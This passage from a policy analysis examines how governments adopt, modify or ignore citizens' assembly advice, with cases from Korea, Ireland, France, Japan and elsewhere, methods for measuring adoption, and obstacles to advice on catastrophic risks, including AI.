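Moon may not have minded the result much. *Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation* (Kim and Bae, 2021) cites a newspaper report from shortly before the process began, in which an official from the governing camp said the reactors were too far advanced to abandon. The panel may therefore have given Moon a way out of a campaign promise. But the pledge to follow the panel's vote was still risky, because if the panel had voted to abandon the reactors, the country would have lost the money already spent and owed about another trillion won in compensation.

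The panel's longer-term advice did not last as well, because a leader's pledge can settle one construction project, but reducing nuclear power takes decades of decisions by several governments. Moon announced that his government would allow no other new reactors, but he could not commit his successors. World Nuclear Association's *South Korea* reports that construction of two more, Shin Hanul 3 and 4, began in May 2025 and May 2026. In two government polls reported by Financial News (2026), more than six in ten respondents supported building new reactors that were already in the national electricity plan. Public opinion may well have changed since 2017, but these respondents, unlike the panel, had not deliberated. Shin-Gori 5, now called Saeul 3, achieved its first chain reaction in April 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Saeul 3's Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation*.

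Anyone copying Moon's pledge should also decide beforehand what to do about a near tie. The margin of error for a random sample of 471 people is about 4.5 percentage points, so a vote of 52 to 48 percent would have committed the country to a result that a second panel could easily have reversed.

### An unwelcome answer in Jeju

In 2018, a deliberative process in the Korean island province of Jeju produced a result the governor did not want. A local ordinance lets 500 residents petition for such a process, and 1,068 did so over what would have been the country's first for-profit hospital. The central government had approved the project in 2015, and the hospital needed only the governor's licence to open. Kim and Bae report that 180 people took part in the final session in October 2018 and that 58.9 per cent opposed the opening.

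The governor said within days that he would respect the advice as far as possible. In December he licensed the hospital anyway, for foreign patients only. The hospital sued over the restriction, and its opponents accused the governor of rejecting the panel's decision. In April 2019 the province withdrew the licence the panel had opposed, but did so because the hospital had not opened in time.

Kim and Bae offer three explanations for the contrast with Shin-Gori. The deliberation in Jeju was worse, partly because the hospital boycotted it and all four speakers in a local television debate opposed the opening. The advice also contradicted the government's policy of developing a medical industry, while the Shin-Gori panel at least supported less nuclear power. Finally, refusing the licence would have wasted the 77.8 billion won already spent on the hospital and exposed the province to a claim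 for damages.

All three are plausible, but we can't tell from two cases which mattered most. The promises were also worded differently. "No matter what" left Moon very little room to refuse, whereas a promise to "respect" advice can mean almost anything. President Macron made a third kind of promise, to pass on the French climate convention's proposals unfiltered, but passing on a proposal does not make it law.

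### An Irish committee

Ireland's assembly on climate change had no such pledge. Its 99 members agreed on 13 recommendations. *Deepening Public Engagement on Climate Change* (Devaney, Torney and colleagues, 2020) describes these as much more radical than many people had expected. Members reached them by majority vote after two weekends, and the chair submitted the report to parliament in April 2018 (Citizens' Assembly, 2018).

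Even before then, the campaign coalition Stop Climate Chaos (2019) had asked for a special parliamentary committee, because one had already dealt with the assembly's report on abortion. Both houses of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, set one up in July. In reply to a parliamentary question that October, the government welcomed the fact that existing plans already addressed many of the recommendations (Oireachtas, 2018). Governments often give this answer when they plan to do nothing new, so the proposals could still have stalled.

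The committee missed its original deadline of 31 January 2019 and finished in late March, after late deliberations over the carbon tax (climatechange.ie, *Committee report marks “new era” for climate policy*, 2019). It turned the assembly's 13 recommendations into more than 40 of its own. According to Irish Environment, the committee also took up several matters the assembly had not directly addressed, and most of its priority recommendations were meant to guide new legislation and a national plan required by EU law. The climate minister, Richard Bruton, promised only to "consider these recommendations" (MerrionStreet, the government's news service, 2019).

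The government published its Climate Action Plan in June 2019, but the plan was not law. Parliament passed a climate law in 2021, more than three years after receiving the assembly's report. The law commits the state to climate neutrality by 2050 and requires a carbon budget for every five-year period.

The committee was slow, but it built support for the advice in several parties, which helped after the 2020 election brought in a new coalition. The Green Party was part of that coalition and would have wanted a climate law anyway, so the committee deserves only some of the credit. The committee stage also let legislators change what the citizens had asked for. The assembly wanted an independent body that could take the state to court over its climate obligations. The 2021 Act strengthened the existing advisory council but did not give it that power.

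### A duty to respond

A 2019 Act obliged Scottish ministers to set up a climate assembly and to publish a response within six months of receiving its report. The assembly reported in June 2021 and the government replied that December. Ministers could still accept a recommendation and do little to carry it out.

The parliament of East Belgium, a small German-speaking region, went further in 2019 by creating a permanent system. A council of 24 citizens, who serve for 18 months, chooses subjects and organises assemblies drawn by lot. After an assembly reports, a parliamentary committee and the responsible minister discuss the recommendations in public with the assembly's members. The committee and minister have to explain whether and how they will carry out each recommendation, and give reasons for any they reject. A later meeting is held to review what they have done.

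Most assemblies break up after delivering their reports, so nobody is responsible for checking progress a year later. East Belgium's council can do this, but it serves a region with fewer than 100,000 people, whose parliament deals with matters such as schools and social care. A national council on catastrophic risk would face ministries with much larger budgets and a habit of secrecy.

Even a law gives only limited protection. The Scottish Act of 2019 also set a target of cutting emissions by 75 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. The Scottish Parliament removed that target in 2024, after the government's advisers concluded that the country could no longer meet it.

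### Agencies and fast legislation

An agency can adopt advice without a new law if it already has the power to act, as NASA could when it chose between two versions of its asteroid mission. In 2005 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several partners asked members of the public and representatives of interested organisations who should get scarce vaccine first in an influenza pandemic. Both groups ranked keeping society functioning first and reducing deaths and hospital admissions second. Federal advisers had recently given more weight to protecting people at high medical risk.

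Federal guidance issued in 2008, after further public meetings, gave high priority to workers in essential services and to vulnerable groups. The public's advice probably contributed, but officials had also consulted specialists and studied which services a pandemic would disrupt. When a new influenza virus spread in 2009, the agency chose different priority groups because that virus mainly affected younger people. Officials can follow a panel's values and still depart from its list, provided they explain how the facts have changed.

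South Korea used the agency route in 2020 to decide whether the Wolsong nuclear plant should get more storage for spent fuel. Asia Business Daily's *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown... Reexamination Committee "81.4% Support Expansion* reports that support for the expansion among a panel of local residents rose from 58.6 to 81.4 per cent over three weeks. The industry ministry kept the final decision. Opponents called the process invalid because it excluded people in the neighbouring city of Ulsan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote*. An agency that plans to rely on a panel therefore needs to decide who counts as affected before it selects the members.

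Taiwan passed a law much faster than Ireland did. In March 2024 its digital ministry invited randomly selected people by text message to an online assembly on fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Several hundred took part and broadly supported making platforms verify their advertisers. In July parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to do this.

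The subject explains much of the speed. Victims were already losing money, the remedy was specific, and hardly anyone openly defends fraudulent advertisements. The government was also under pressure to act, so it might have proposed similar rules without the assembly. A law to limit the training of advanced AI models would have powerful opponents and no comparable group of victims asking for help.

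### Buying only approved AI

Frazier's proposal for a randomly selected council on AI constitutions relies on the US government's purchasing power instead of a law regulating AI models. Members would serve for two years, and the procedure would work like this:

1. AI developers and research organisations submit constitutions. Members of the public can submit one too if they collect 100,000 signatures.
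2. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) checks the submissions for gaps and undue risks, and evaluates how models trained under each one perform.
3. The council selects three, which stay in force for two years.
4. Federal agencies write into their contracts that a model must follow one of the three.
5. If new capabilities make a constitution inadequate, CAISI can reconvene the council and suggest amendments. Later councils can keep, amend or replace what they inherit.

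Companies could refuse and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few would. He also thinks private buyers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. This is plausible for banks or hospitals, which often want a standard that somebody else has checked.

The proposal does less to reduce catastrophic risk. Frazier's plan would let a developer sell the government a model that follows an approved constitution while offering a more dangerous one to everyone else. The council would also select texts rather than write them, so if every submission omitted the same safeguard, the council couldn't add it until it had a chance to amend a text. A new administration could also drop the requirement from future contracts unless Congress had put it into law.

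### Whether a mini-public should bind

Frazier's council would make the final choice, and CAISI could advise but not overrule it. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that giving a mini-public this kind of power would force everyone else to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. Voters defer to members of parliament too, but they can pick a candidate who shares their aims and vote that person out later.

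Supporters of binding panels might answer that the members resemble the public, so they reach the conclusions the public would have reached with enough time and information. Lafont replies that a panel resembles the public only until it deliberates. The members then learn things and change their minds, while everyone else's views stay the same. Better deliberation may widen this gap between the panel and the public.

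Panel members also continue to disagree after deliberating. In the Korean case, four in ten participants still opposed the two reactors after studying the evidence, so an opponent who was not on the panel has no obvious reason to assume that she would have come to support them. If the result is automatically binding, nobody has to persuade opponents like her before it takes effect.

In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore defends lawmaking by bodies whose members are chosen by lottery. She argues that elections favour people who are rich, well connected or unusually confident, whereas a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of holding power. Diverse groups may also solve problems better than groups of similar people, because their members notice different things. Citizens could authorise such a body by voting to create it, and keep some control over it through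 petitions, referendums and taking turns as members.

This is a good reply to the claim that only elections can produce legitimate representatives, but it is less convincing on accountability. A voter who approved the system in a referendum may still find one of its decisions disastrous, and the members who made it will have finished their terms. Rotation makes it harder for lobbyists to build long relationships with members, but it also means no member has to face voters after a mistake.

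Binding power would also make control of the process more valuable. The people who write the remit and briefing, who are also unelected, would influence the law and not just a recommendation. Companies with billions at stake would have stronger reasons to capture the staff, choose the witnesses or pressure individual members than they would if the process were only advisory.

Lafont's objection is strongest when the alternative is an accountable parliament. Companies currently set the values of leading AI models, as Frazier points out, and the public did not choose their staff and cannot remove them. A lottery-chosen council would be an improvement by Lafont's own standards, because it would at least take the decision away from private companies. But Congress could do that too, so the comparison supports public control in general, not necessarily a binding panel.

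For most decisions on catastrophic risk, advice that the government has a duty to respond to seems the better choice. Elected politicians stay responsible, and the public can read and judge their reasons. The duty needs to include a deadline, a named minister who answers each recommendation separately, and a public review about a year later. This would not force a reluctant government to act. A parliament that wanted more certainty could promise a vote on every recommendation the government rejects, so that legislators also have to take a public position.

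An elected leader can reasonably pledge to follow a panel on a narrow choice, as Moon did, if every option is lawful, affordable, and can be carried out with a single order. Voters can then hold the leader accountable for the pledge. If the decision is permanent or would restrict people's basic rights, a referendum is a fairer way to bind everyone. A panel can still help by writing a short guide for voters, as one does in Oregon, so that others can learn from its work.

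## Measuring how much of the advice was adopted

Estimates of how much of a panel's advice became policy depend heavily on what people count. A single analysis of the French climate convention's 149 proposals can support a claim that the state adopted 12 per cent of them or that it adopted 83 per cent.

### A French proposal from promise to decree

President Macron announced the convention in April 2019 after the "yellow vest" protests, fuelled by a planned rise in the carbon tax. Its 150 members met from October 2019 to June 2020 to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), they produced a 460-page report containing 149 measures. In the final vote on the whole report, 95 per cent of the votes cast were in favour (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2020).

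Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. At the end of June he rejected three: a tax on large dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a new preamble to the constitution. It was unclear from the start what he had promised to do with the other 146. In a question recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*, an opposition member described him as ready to open a discussion on them. But *Deliberating on Climate Action*, by researchers who observed the convention, describes a commitment to follow them.

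One of the 146 would have ended domestic flights by 2025 on routes where a train takes less than four hours. Its history shows why it helps to record five things separately:

| What to record | What happened to the flight ban |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Macron did not include it among his three rejections in June 2020 |
| Partial adoption | The government's bill covered only routes where the train takes less than two and a half hours |
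| Legal enactment | Parliament passed the ban in July 2021 as part of the Climate and Resilience law |
| Implementation | A decree of May 2023 put it into effect, and it covered three routes from Paris-Orly airport |
| Causal influence | Doubtful, because Air France had already given up those routes in 2020 as a condition of state aid |

A newspaper could truthfully report that France had adopted the citizens' flight ban, or that the ban had stopped hardly any flights.

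Counting also gives every proposal equal weight. Suppose a panel makes ten proposals, of which nine would each cut emissions by a million tonnes and the tenth would cut them by 21 million. A government that carries out the nine small ones has adopted 90 per cent of the advice but will achieve only 30 per cent of the cuts. The number of proposals also depends partly on drafting. Britain's climate assembly covered similar ground in a longer report, but Carnegie counts only a little over fifty recommendations in it.

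### Why the French counts differ

Ministries and parliament changed many of the proposals. The convention wanted to ban advertising for the highest-emitting products in all media. *Tableau comparatif* (2021), by the French environmental network Réseau Action Climat, tracks this and other proposals through the government's bill and the versions that each house of parliament passed. The final law banned advertisements for fossil fuels and, from 2028, for the most polluting cars. The convention also wanted compulsory labels showing the carbon impact of products. The bill made them depend on an evaluation of trials but did not specify whether these were the trials already under way, according to a comparison on the convention's own website (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2021).

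A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution came to nothing because the two houses could not agree on the wording.

The dispute over the totals is mostly about the coding rule, the test a measure must pass to count as adopted. The strictest rule came from the members of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, which had defined "without filter" as passing on its proposals without rewording or adapting them, so any change would break the promise.

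The government judged its own record far more generously. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 proposals that the group thought belonged in the 2021 budget bill but could not find there, although the government considered them partly or completely implemented. One was to develop compostable, bio-based packaging until single-use plastic packaging disappeared. The government's comment on it cited €80 million to help municipalities meet their duties on organic waste, which might make compostable packaging more useful but doesn't fund its development.

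The consultancy Carbone 4 found that the state had taken up 18 proposals "as is", adopted 105 in part and left out 26. The adoption rate is 12 per cent if only the 18 count, and 83 per cent if partial adoptions are included. A minister and a disappointed member could therefore accept all of Carbone 4's judgements and still disagree about whether the state had adopted most of the proposals.

The measured level of adoption also depends on which government actions people count. Extinction Rebellion UK's *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* counted 46 proposals in the bill before it reached the Senate, 17 of them only in part. That count leaves out anything the government did through budgets or regulations.

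In February 2021, before parliament had debated the bill, the members scored the government's decisions at 2.5 out of 10 for bringing France closer to its emissions target. According to Natura Sciences, none of the six groups of proposals got a pass mark. The members were judging how ambitious the decisions were, so a government that adopted most of a panel's proposals could still deserve a low score if it had weakened the important ones.

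*Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), the best independent study, came four years later. It found that the government had implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations in full and another 51 per cent in modified form. The share of full adoptions is higher than Carbone 4's, perhaps because some measures came after the law. The share of partial adoptions is lower, so the two studies probably also drew the line between "partly" and "not at all" differently. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations, which is some evidence that it is worth specifying who should do what by when.

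### Comparing advice with earlier plans

None of these totals shows how much the government would have done anyway. The Belgian political scientists Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts devised the sequential impact matrix to account for this. It compares each recommendation with what decision-makers wanted before the panel met. In *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, Vrydagh (2022) applied it to a panel of 40 Brussels residents who spent four days in 2017 discussing transport and wrote 74 ideas for the region's ten-year mobility plan. The regional government approved the plan's first version in April 2019.

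| Influence | How the idea relates to earlier plans | Fully adopted | Partly | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Decision-makers already wanted it | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Enriching | They wanted something similar, and the panel added to it | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Innovating | It did not appear in their plans | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Shifting | It would radically change their course | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inhibiting | It would make them abandon a plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

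The plan contained 48 of the 74 ideas (65 per cent) at least in part, and 43 per cent in full. Only seven ideas (9 per cent) were both new and fully adopted. The government fully adopted 57 per cent of the ideas that matched or built on its existing plans, compared with 23 per cent of the new ones.

For example, the panel asked for one central platform with information on every way of travelling. To place this request in the matrix, Vrydagh first looked for the idea in the 2014 coalition agreement and the election manifesto of the transport minister's party. Neither mentioned it, so when he compared the panel's text with the mobility plan, he classed the platform as an innovating influence.

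Vrydagh then interviewed seven people who had organised the panel or dealt with its results, and the officials among them could not remember learning any new ideas from it. These officials were transport specialists who had probably already thought of such a platform but had not published the idea. A baseline taken only from politicians' documents will therefore tend to overstate how many of a panel's ideas were new.

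The interviews also revealed an influence that the matrix did not measure. A recommendation that only repeats a government's plan can still help the plan survive. In this case, the plan took a clear position against cars while the press was attacking the transport administration. One official called the panel's support a "godsend", and officials said it gave them confidence and helped them show politicians that ordinary residents agreed.

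Partial adoption can be misleading too. The panel wanted a road toll that only people from outside Brussels would pay. The administration preferred a charge per kilometre for everyone, because exempting residents would have broken European law and residents also caused much of the traffic. Vrydagh couldn't rule out that these reasons were a pretext. If the reasons were sincere, officials had kept the purpose of the recommendation and corrected its details.

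The French flight ban is harder to classify. The government set the threshold of two and a half hours in spring 2020, before the convention reported, as a condition of its aid to Air France. The final law kept that threshold without the extension to four hours that would have enriched it, so it looks like a continuous influence. But the convention had been meeting since October 2019, and its discussions may have influenced the condition. To avoid this problem, a baseline has to date from before the first meeting.

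### Testing whether the panel made the difference

Even a good baseline can't rule out other causes, such as an election or a campaign that made the same demand. *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* proposes asking whether each decision would have happened without the process. The method draws on Bayesian process tracing, in which researchers ask how much more likely a piece of evidence would be if the panel had caused the decision than if it hadn't.

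Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that an assembly caused a ministry to keep a measure, then finds an internal memo in which officials cite the assembly's vote as the reason. If such a memo is four times as likely when the assembly caused the decision as when it did not, the odds become four to one, or a probability of 80 per cent. A press release thanking the assembly would hardly change the odds, since the ministry would probably have issued one in either case.

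The method's designers applied it to Berlin's climate assembly and found that only a small share of the proposals had influenced decisions. They did so by encouraging policymakers, enriching existing policies or breaking a deadlock.

A strict causal test will usually give a much lower figure than a comparison of texts. This may partly explain why the French study seems to disagree with *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a review by the British research centre CAST, which concludes that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence on policy. Averchenkova and colleagues report that several of the French recommendations were not part of the established political debate beforehand, so the convention probably also had some influence on the agenda.

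### What predicted adoption in Spain

To find out which kinds of proposals governments adopt, researchers need to study many proposals from many processes. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2017) followed 571 proposals from 39 local processes in 25 Spanish municipalities. The processes took place between 2007 and 2011 and included advisory councils, strategic planning and participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend part of a public budget. The researchers randomly selected up to 20 proposals from each process and checked in 2014 what had happened to them, using official documents and 162 interviews. They left out 40 proposals because important informants contradicted each other.

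Municipalities had fully implemented 35 per cent of the proposals. They had modified or partly implemented about 31 per cent and rejected about the same share. The researchers then estimated how each feature changed a proposal's chances when the others stayed the same:

| Feature | Chance of full implementation with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Governing politicians and the responsible civil servants both fully supported the proposal | 46% | 17% |
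| It came from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |
| It challenged existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |

Expensive proposals were about 20 percentage points more likely to fail than cheap ones, and money from outside the municipality reduced the risk of rejection by about 15 points. Proposals from processes with facilitators, good information and outside consultants also did better, with a 45 per cent chance of being fully implemented. The municipality's size, wealth and experience of participation made no clear difference.

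Font and colleagues call the pattern cherry-picking, and Vrydagh found a similar one in Brussels. The estimate for internal support may be too high, because officials interviewed three to seven years later could have remembered supporting whatever they ended up doing. The advantage of well-run processes is also hard to interpret, since a council that pays for facilitators may already have intended to listen.

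The Spanish average is probably too optimistic for national proposals on catastrophic risk, which tend to be costlier and more disruptive. Most of the Spanish proposals were modest, such as a walking trail from a castle, and the sample probably missed badly run processes that left no records.

### A checklist for judging a process

1. **Record a baseline before the first meeting.** It should list the relevant laws, bills, budgets and party commitments. Somebody should also interview the officials in charge, since their plans may not be public.
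2. **Publish the coding rule before the recommendations arrive.** The rule should define full and partial adoption with examples, and two people should apply it independently. They should report full and partial adoptions separately and note which recommendations matter most, ideally according to the panel itself.
3. **Require a reason for every rejection or change.** A useful reason makes clear whether the recommendation was unlawful, too expensive or simply unwelcome. In France, the member of parliament Paula Forteza asked the environment minister in May 2021 about the "without filter" promise. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (2021), the question lapsed 13 months later, when the parliamentary term ended.
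4. **Review the results after one, three and five years.** The first review can check what the government has agreed to and drafted, the second what has become law, and the third what has changed in practice and whether the panel was responsible. For the French flight ban, a review after one year would have found a bill still in the Senate, and a review after three years would have found a decree only a few weeks old. Somebody outside the government should have the money and the mandate for all three reviews before the panel breaks up. In Missions Publiques' *Citizens assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*, Graham Smith, who worked on both the French and the Spanish studies, blames part of the disappointment with assemblies on short political memories and a lack of follow-up.

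## Obstacles particular to catastrophic risk

Advice on catastrophic risk has to last longer than most advice because the danger may take decades to arrive. In the meantime, ministers lose office, industries object and the technology changes.

### A change of government

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Japan's government, led by the Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ), promised to review energy policy from scratch and to involve the public. Under the three options it offered, nuclear power would supply 0, 15, or 20 to 25 per cent of the country's electricity in 2030, down from 26 per cent in 2010.

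*Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White, 2015) describes the national debate that followed in July and August 2012. The government held hearings in 11 places, received 89,124 written comments and commissioned a two-day deliberative poll. Nearly 90 per cent of the comments favoured a phase-out, but a campaign network had urged people to write in, so the poll was a better guide to the views of a cross-section of the public. According to The Japan Times' *Nuclear option nixed by 50 on energy policy poll* (2012), support for the zero option rose from 32.6 per cent in the first survey to 41.1 per cent after participants had received reading material, and to 46.7 per cent at the end. Eco-Business' *Japan citizens favor zero nuclear in debate over energy options* reports that 16 per cent finally chose the middle option and 13 per cent the highest. The remaining participants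 supported more than one option.

A government panel that reviewed the whole debate concluded that at least half the public wanted to stop depending on nuclear power eventually. On 14 September, ministers published a strategy that aimed to make zero nuclear power possible in the 2030s. The strategy can't be attributed to the poll alone, because crowds were also protesting outside the prime minister's office every Friday. A former official who helped draft the strategy told White that without the debate and the protests together, the government would have chosen 15 per cent.

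Five days later the cabinet declined to adopt the strategy outright, saying only that it would make future policy "taking into account" the document while consulting local governments and other countries. Industry had objected, and so had Aomori prefecture, which stored spent nuclear fuel and threatened to send it back to the power plants. The US government worried about American reactor makers, which depended on Japanese industry.

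The DPJ lost the election that December. The new government, led by the Liberal Democratic Party, returned energy policy to the pro-nuclear industry ministry. It also started another review but submitted no documents from the national debate to it. When campaigners asked about the phase-out, officials replied that the cabinet had never confirmed it. In its April 2014 energy plan, the government called nuclear power "an important base-load power source" and set no figure for reducing it.

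According to exit polls, most voters in December still favoured a phase-out, but they had voted on other issues. Voters choose a whole government at once, so they can remove a policy they like without meaning to. White thinks a longer debate with follow-up exercises around the country might have made the phase-out hard for any party to ignore, which is plausible but untested.

The evidence is better for winning support in several parties and then passing a law, as Ireland did after its climate assembly. A government can still undo a law, as Scotland's did with its 2030 emissions target, but it has to win a vote in parliament, whereas Japan's government only had to reinterpret one vague sentence.

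### Advice that never becomes a rule

Emergency plans usually have no deadline for approval. Officials have more urgent work before the emergency, and once it starts, approving a plan to ration treatment means announcing that some patients may be left to die.

Between 2012 and 2014, a team led by Johns Hopkins held 15 half-day forums to try to settle in advance who should get a ventilator if a pandemic left too few. *Getting Real* (Elson, Gwon and colleagues, 2021) reports that 324 people took part, in eight forums for the public and seven for disaster and health workers. Participants compared six principles for allocating ventilators. Asked which to apply first, 37.6 per cent chose saving the most years of life, 31.2 per cent chose a patient's chance of surviving the current illness, and 17.2 per cent chose a patient's value to others, for example as a parent or an essential worker. Many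 objected at first to taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with a better chance. By the end of the forum, about half the respondents had changed their minds on this question.

The governor probably had the power to act on the results, because the Maryland Attorney General had advised in 2015 that a court would likely let a governor adopt criteria for allocating ventilators during a declared emergency. The team finished its framework in August 2017, after funding delays, and the state did nothing with it. Elson and colleagues, some of whom were close to the process, write that they don't know why.

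Maryland's governor declared a Covid-19 emergency on 5 March 2020. By June he had issued no order on rationing, according to Ropes & Gray's *Key Considerations for COVID-19 Emergency Triage Policies in Maryland* (2020). Five hospital systems, which ran about half the state's hospitals, had turned the framework into a working plan and sent drafts to his office. He put the plan on hold until it was needed. Without an order, hospitals had no common rule, and doctors who followed the plan lacked the legal protection an order would have given them. At one small hospital on the Eastern Shore, the director of chaplaincy had to search for information on what to do if supplies ran out.

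The obvious remedy is for the governor to sign the order in advance and attach a measurable trigger. The hospitals have since agreed on such a trigger for intensive care, in a framework they negotiated with disability and older people's groups, the Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022). A hospital would start rationing when only 5 per cent of its intensive care beds are free. But ten years after the first forum, the framework is still only a recommendation.

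The American guidance on pandemic vaccines is modest evidence that advance rules help, because in 2009 officials already had a published list to adapt.

### A single political sponsor

In 2016, a citizens' jury in South Australia considered whether the state should store and dispose of other countries' nuclear waste. A waste store is unlikely to threaten a whole country, but like most protection against catastrophe, it needs support from many successive governments.

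A royal commission had estimated that the plan would bring billions of dollars into the state's economy, and the Labor premier, Jay Weatherill, was its leading advocate. The jury's 350 members met for six days over three weekends and heard more than 100 witnesses, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. Two-thirds of them opposed the plan under any circumstances.

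Within a week, the Liberal opposition leader, Steven Marshall, withdrew his party's support. He had spent part of that week touring a waste repository in Finland. In InDaily's *DUMPED* (2016), Weatherill calls this response "panicked and opportunistic". But Weatherill didn't accept the jury's answer. He proposed a statewide referendum, saying "the people should decide, not political parties" (SBS, *SA to push on with nuclear dump talks*).

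Weatherill gave up on the dump in June 2017. He said that a matter needing support "over decades and decades" would never go anywhere without both major parties (South Australian Hansard, *Parliamentary Procedure*, 2017). He told Richardson (2017), in *There's no foreseeable opportunity for this*, that he did not regret using the jury, which had expressed the wider community's solidarity with Aboriginal people. That November, according to South Australian Hansard, a Liberal member told parliament that Labor still wanted the dump and that the Liberals would campaign on the issue until the March 2018 election.

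The plan was dropped, as the jury had advised, but the jury's advice doesn't seem to have been enough to stop it. Weatherill was ready to go back to the voters, and he said he could not proceed because he had lost the other party's support. A yes from the jury would have been just as easy to overturn, because any later opposition leader could have campaigned against the dump and cancelled it after winning office.

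Both main parties could instead approve the remit and state, before the first meeting, what they would do if the answer were yes and what they would do if it were no. There is little evidence on how well this works. The Liberals had been willing to let the investigation continue, but they withdrew this informal support once the result became unpopular. A written commitment would be more embarrassing to break. President Moon's pledge in South Korea held for two reactors, but not for the decades of policy that were supposed to follow.

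### Costs now, benefits later

In Japan, the electricity companies, Aomori prefecture and the American reactor makers all knew what they would lose from a nuclear phase-out. The people it might have saved from a future accident could not lobby for it, because they could not know who they were and some may not have been born yet.

Politicians also get little credit for a disaster that does not happen. *The need for long-term thinking* (Wilson, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that put the chance of nuclear war at between 0.3 and 3 per cent a year. On the crude assumption that this chance stays constant, there is a 1 to 9 per cent chance of a nuclear war during a New Zealand government's three-year term. A government that made no preparations could therefore expect, at least nine times out of ten, to reach the next election without a nuclear war, having spent the money on something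 more popular.

The same neglect is much riskier for voters. Wilson and colleagues point out that the median New Zealander is 37 and will probably live for about another 50 years. The chance of a nuclear war in that time is between 14 and 78 per cent on those estimates. An organiser can put this comparison in a briefing without asking anyone to care about people who don't yet exist.

New Zealand's pandemic preparations show how the neglect happens. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, write that the country planned for influenza and had not considered closing the border or running managed quarantine, the measures it later relied on against Covid-19. Experts had expected a coronavirus pandemic since the SARS outbreak of 2003. Wilson and colleagues add that governments had ignored warnings about the gaps, including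 some of their own.

Boyd and Wilson suggest a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who would report to parliament, not a minister. They argue that such a body should also publish its work and compare all the major dangers, since every department thinks its own risks are important. The proposal is untested, and the nearest existing measure, the long-term insights briefings, has had mixed results. The 2025 briefing on hazards showed that officials who are required to write about the future can still choose the easier parts of it.

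It is hard to see when a policy has prevented a catastrophe. A partial solution is to measure something that happens every year, such as the share of test orders for hazardous DNA that suppliers stop.

### Evidence that officials will not share

Biosecurity and defence officials can easily dismiss a panel's advice by citing secret evidence, since the panel's members can't check whether that evidence would have changed their minds.

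New Zealand had a national register of about 42 major risks when Boyd and Wilson wrote in 2021, but the government kept it secret. It released part of a summary on terrorism after the Christchurch mosque attacks of 2019, and only because a journalist had requested it. The summary rated the threat "very high" after the attacks. Boyd and Wilson could not find out the earlier rating, which citizens would need to judge whether officials had seen the danger coming.

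One proposal is to publish the national risk register without the sensitive parts, since some details could expose weaknesses in security or damage relations with other countries. The United Kingdom's public register shows that a government can do this, but also that a public register can lack detail. When the proposal was made, the UK register mentioned nuclear attack but not the cooling of the climate that might follow, and it referred to AI once. New Zealand has since published its own register, which leaves out how likely each risk is. Neither case shows that publishing a register makes officials take public advice more seriously.

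Another approach, which Rose (2026) proposes in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, is for the public to set values and priorities for AI while experts handle implementation and matters "beyond public view", such as national security. This might suit rules on privacy or jobs. But the most serious dangers from AI, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, are national security matters, so the public would have the least say over them. Citizens can set limits on such risks without seeing intelligence reports.

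Participants also need some reason to trust the people who have seen the secret evidence. According to *Nuclear energy policy and national deliberative poll*, participants in Japan's poll could not find any authority they considered reliable on key points, even among nuclear specialists. An official who told them that secret evidence supported nuclear power would probably not have persuaded many. Reviewers with security clearance would meet the same distrust unless critics of the ministry had a say in choosing them.

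### The pace of AI

Turning a mini-public's recommendations into policy often takes longer than the six or seven months of the mini-public itself. Taiwan passed its law on fraudulent advertisements within months of its online assembly, but Ireland's climate law took more than three years. A government can lose interest in that time, as Australia's did in mandatory guardrails for AI.

Leading AI developers now replace their best models within months. At the Irish pace, a panel that started work in early 2025 would still be waiting for a law in late 2026, after several generations of models. Its briefing could also be badly out of date by then, since even skilled forecasters have underestimated AI's progress. Rose describes policymakers as playing cat and mouse with the technology, and cites Colorado, which repealed and replaced its landmark AI law.

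Governments can consult the public faster than they can run a mini-public. *Public participation in crisis policymaking* describes how 30,000 Dutch citizens advised their government on relaxing its Covid-19 lockdown. The online consultation reached far more people than a mini-public could, but participants did not spend days questioning witnesses and one another.

Japan organised real deliberation quickly, holding a deliberative poll five weeks after the government announced its programme on 29 June 2012. In *Public Participation in Decision-Making on Energy Policy*, Mikami (2015) recalls that he and other researchers warned on the day of the announcement that the schedule left too little time to prepare. They also warned that the poll had no independent steering body. The government then set up a steering committee, but the committee could not extend the schedule. Supporters of nuclear power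 later used the haste to attack the result.

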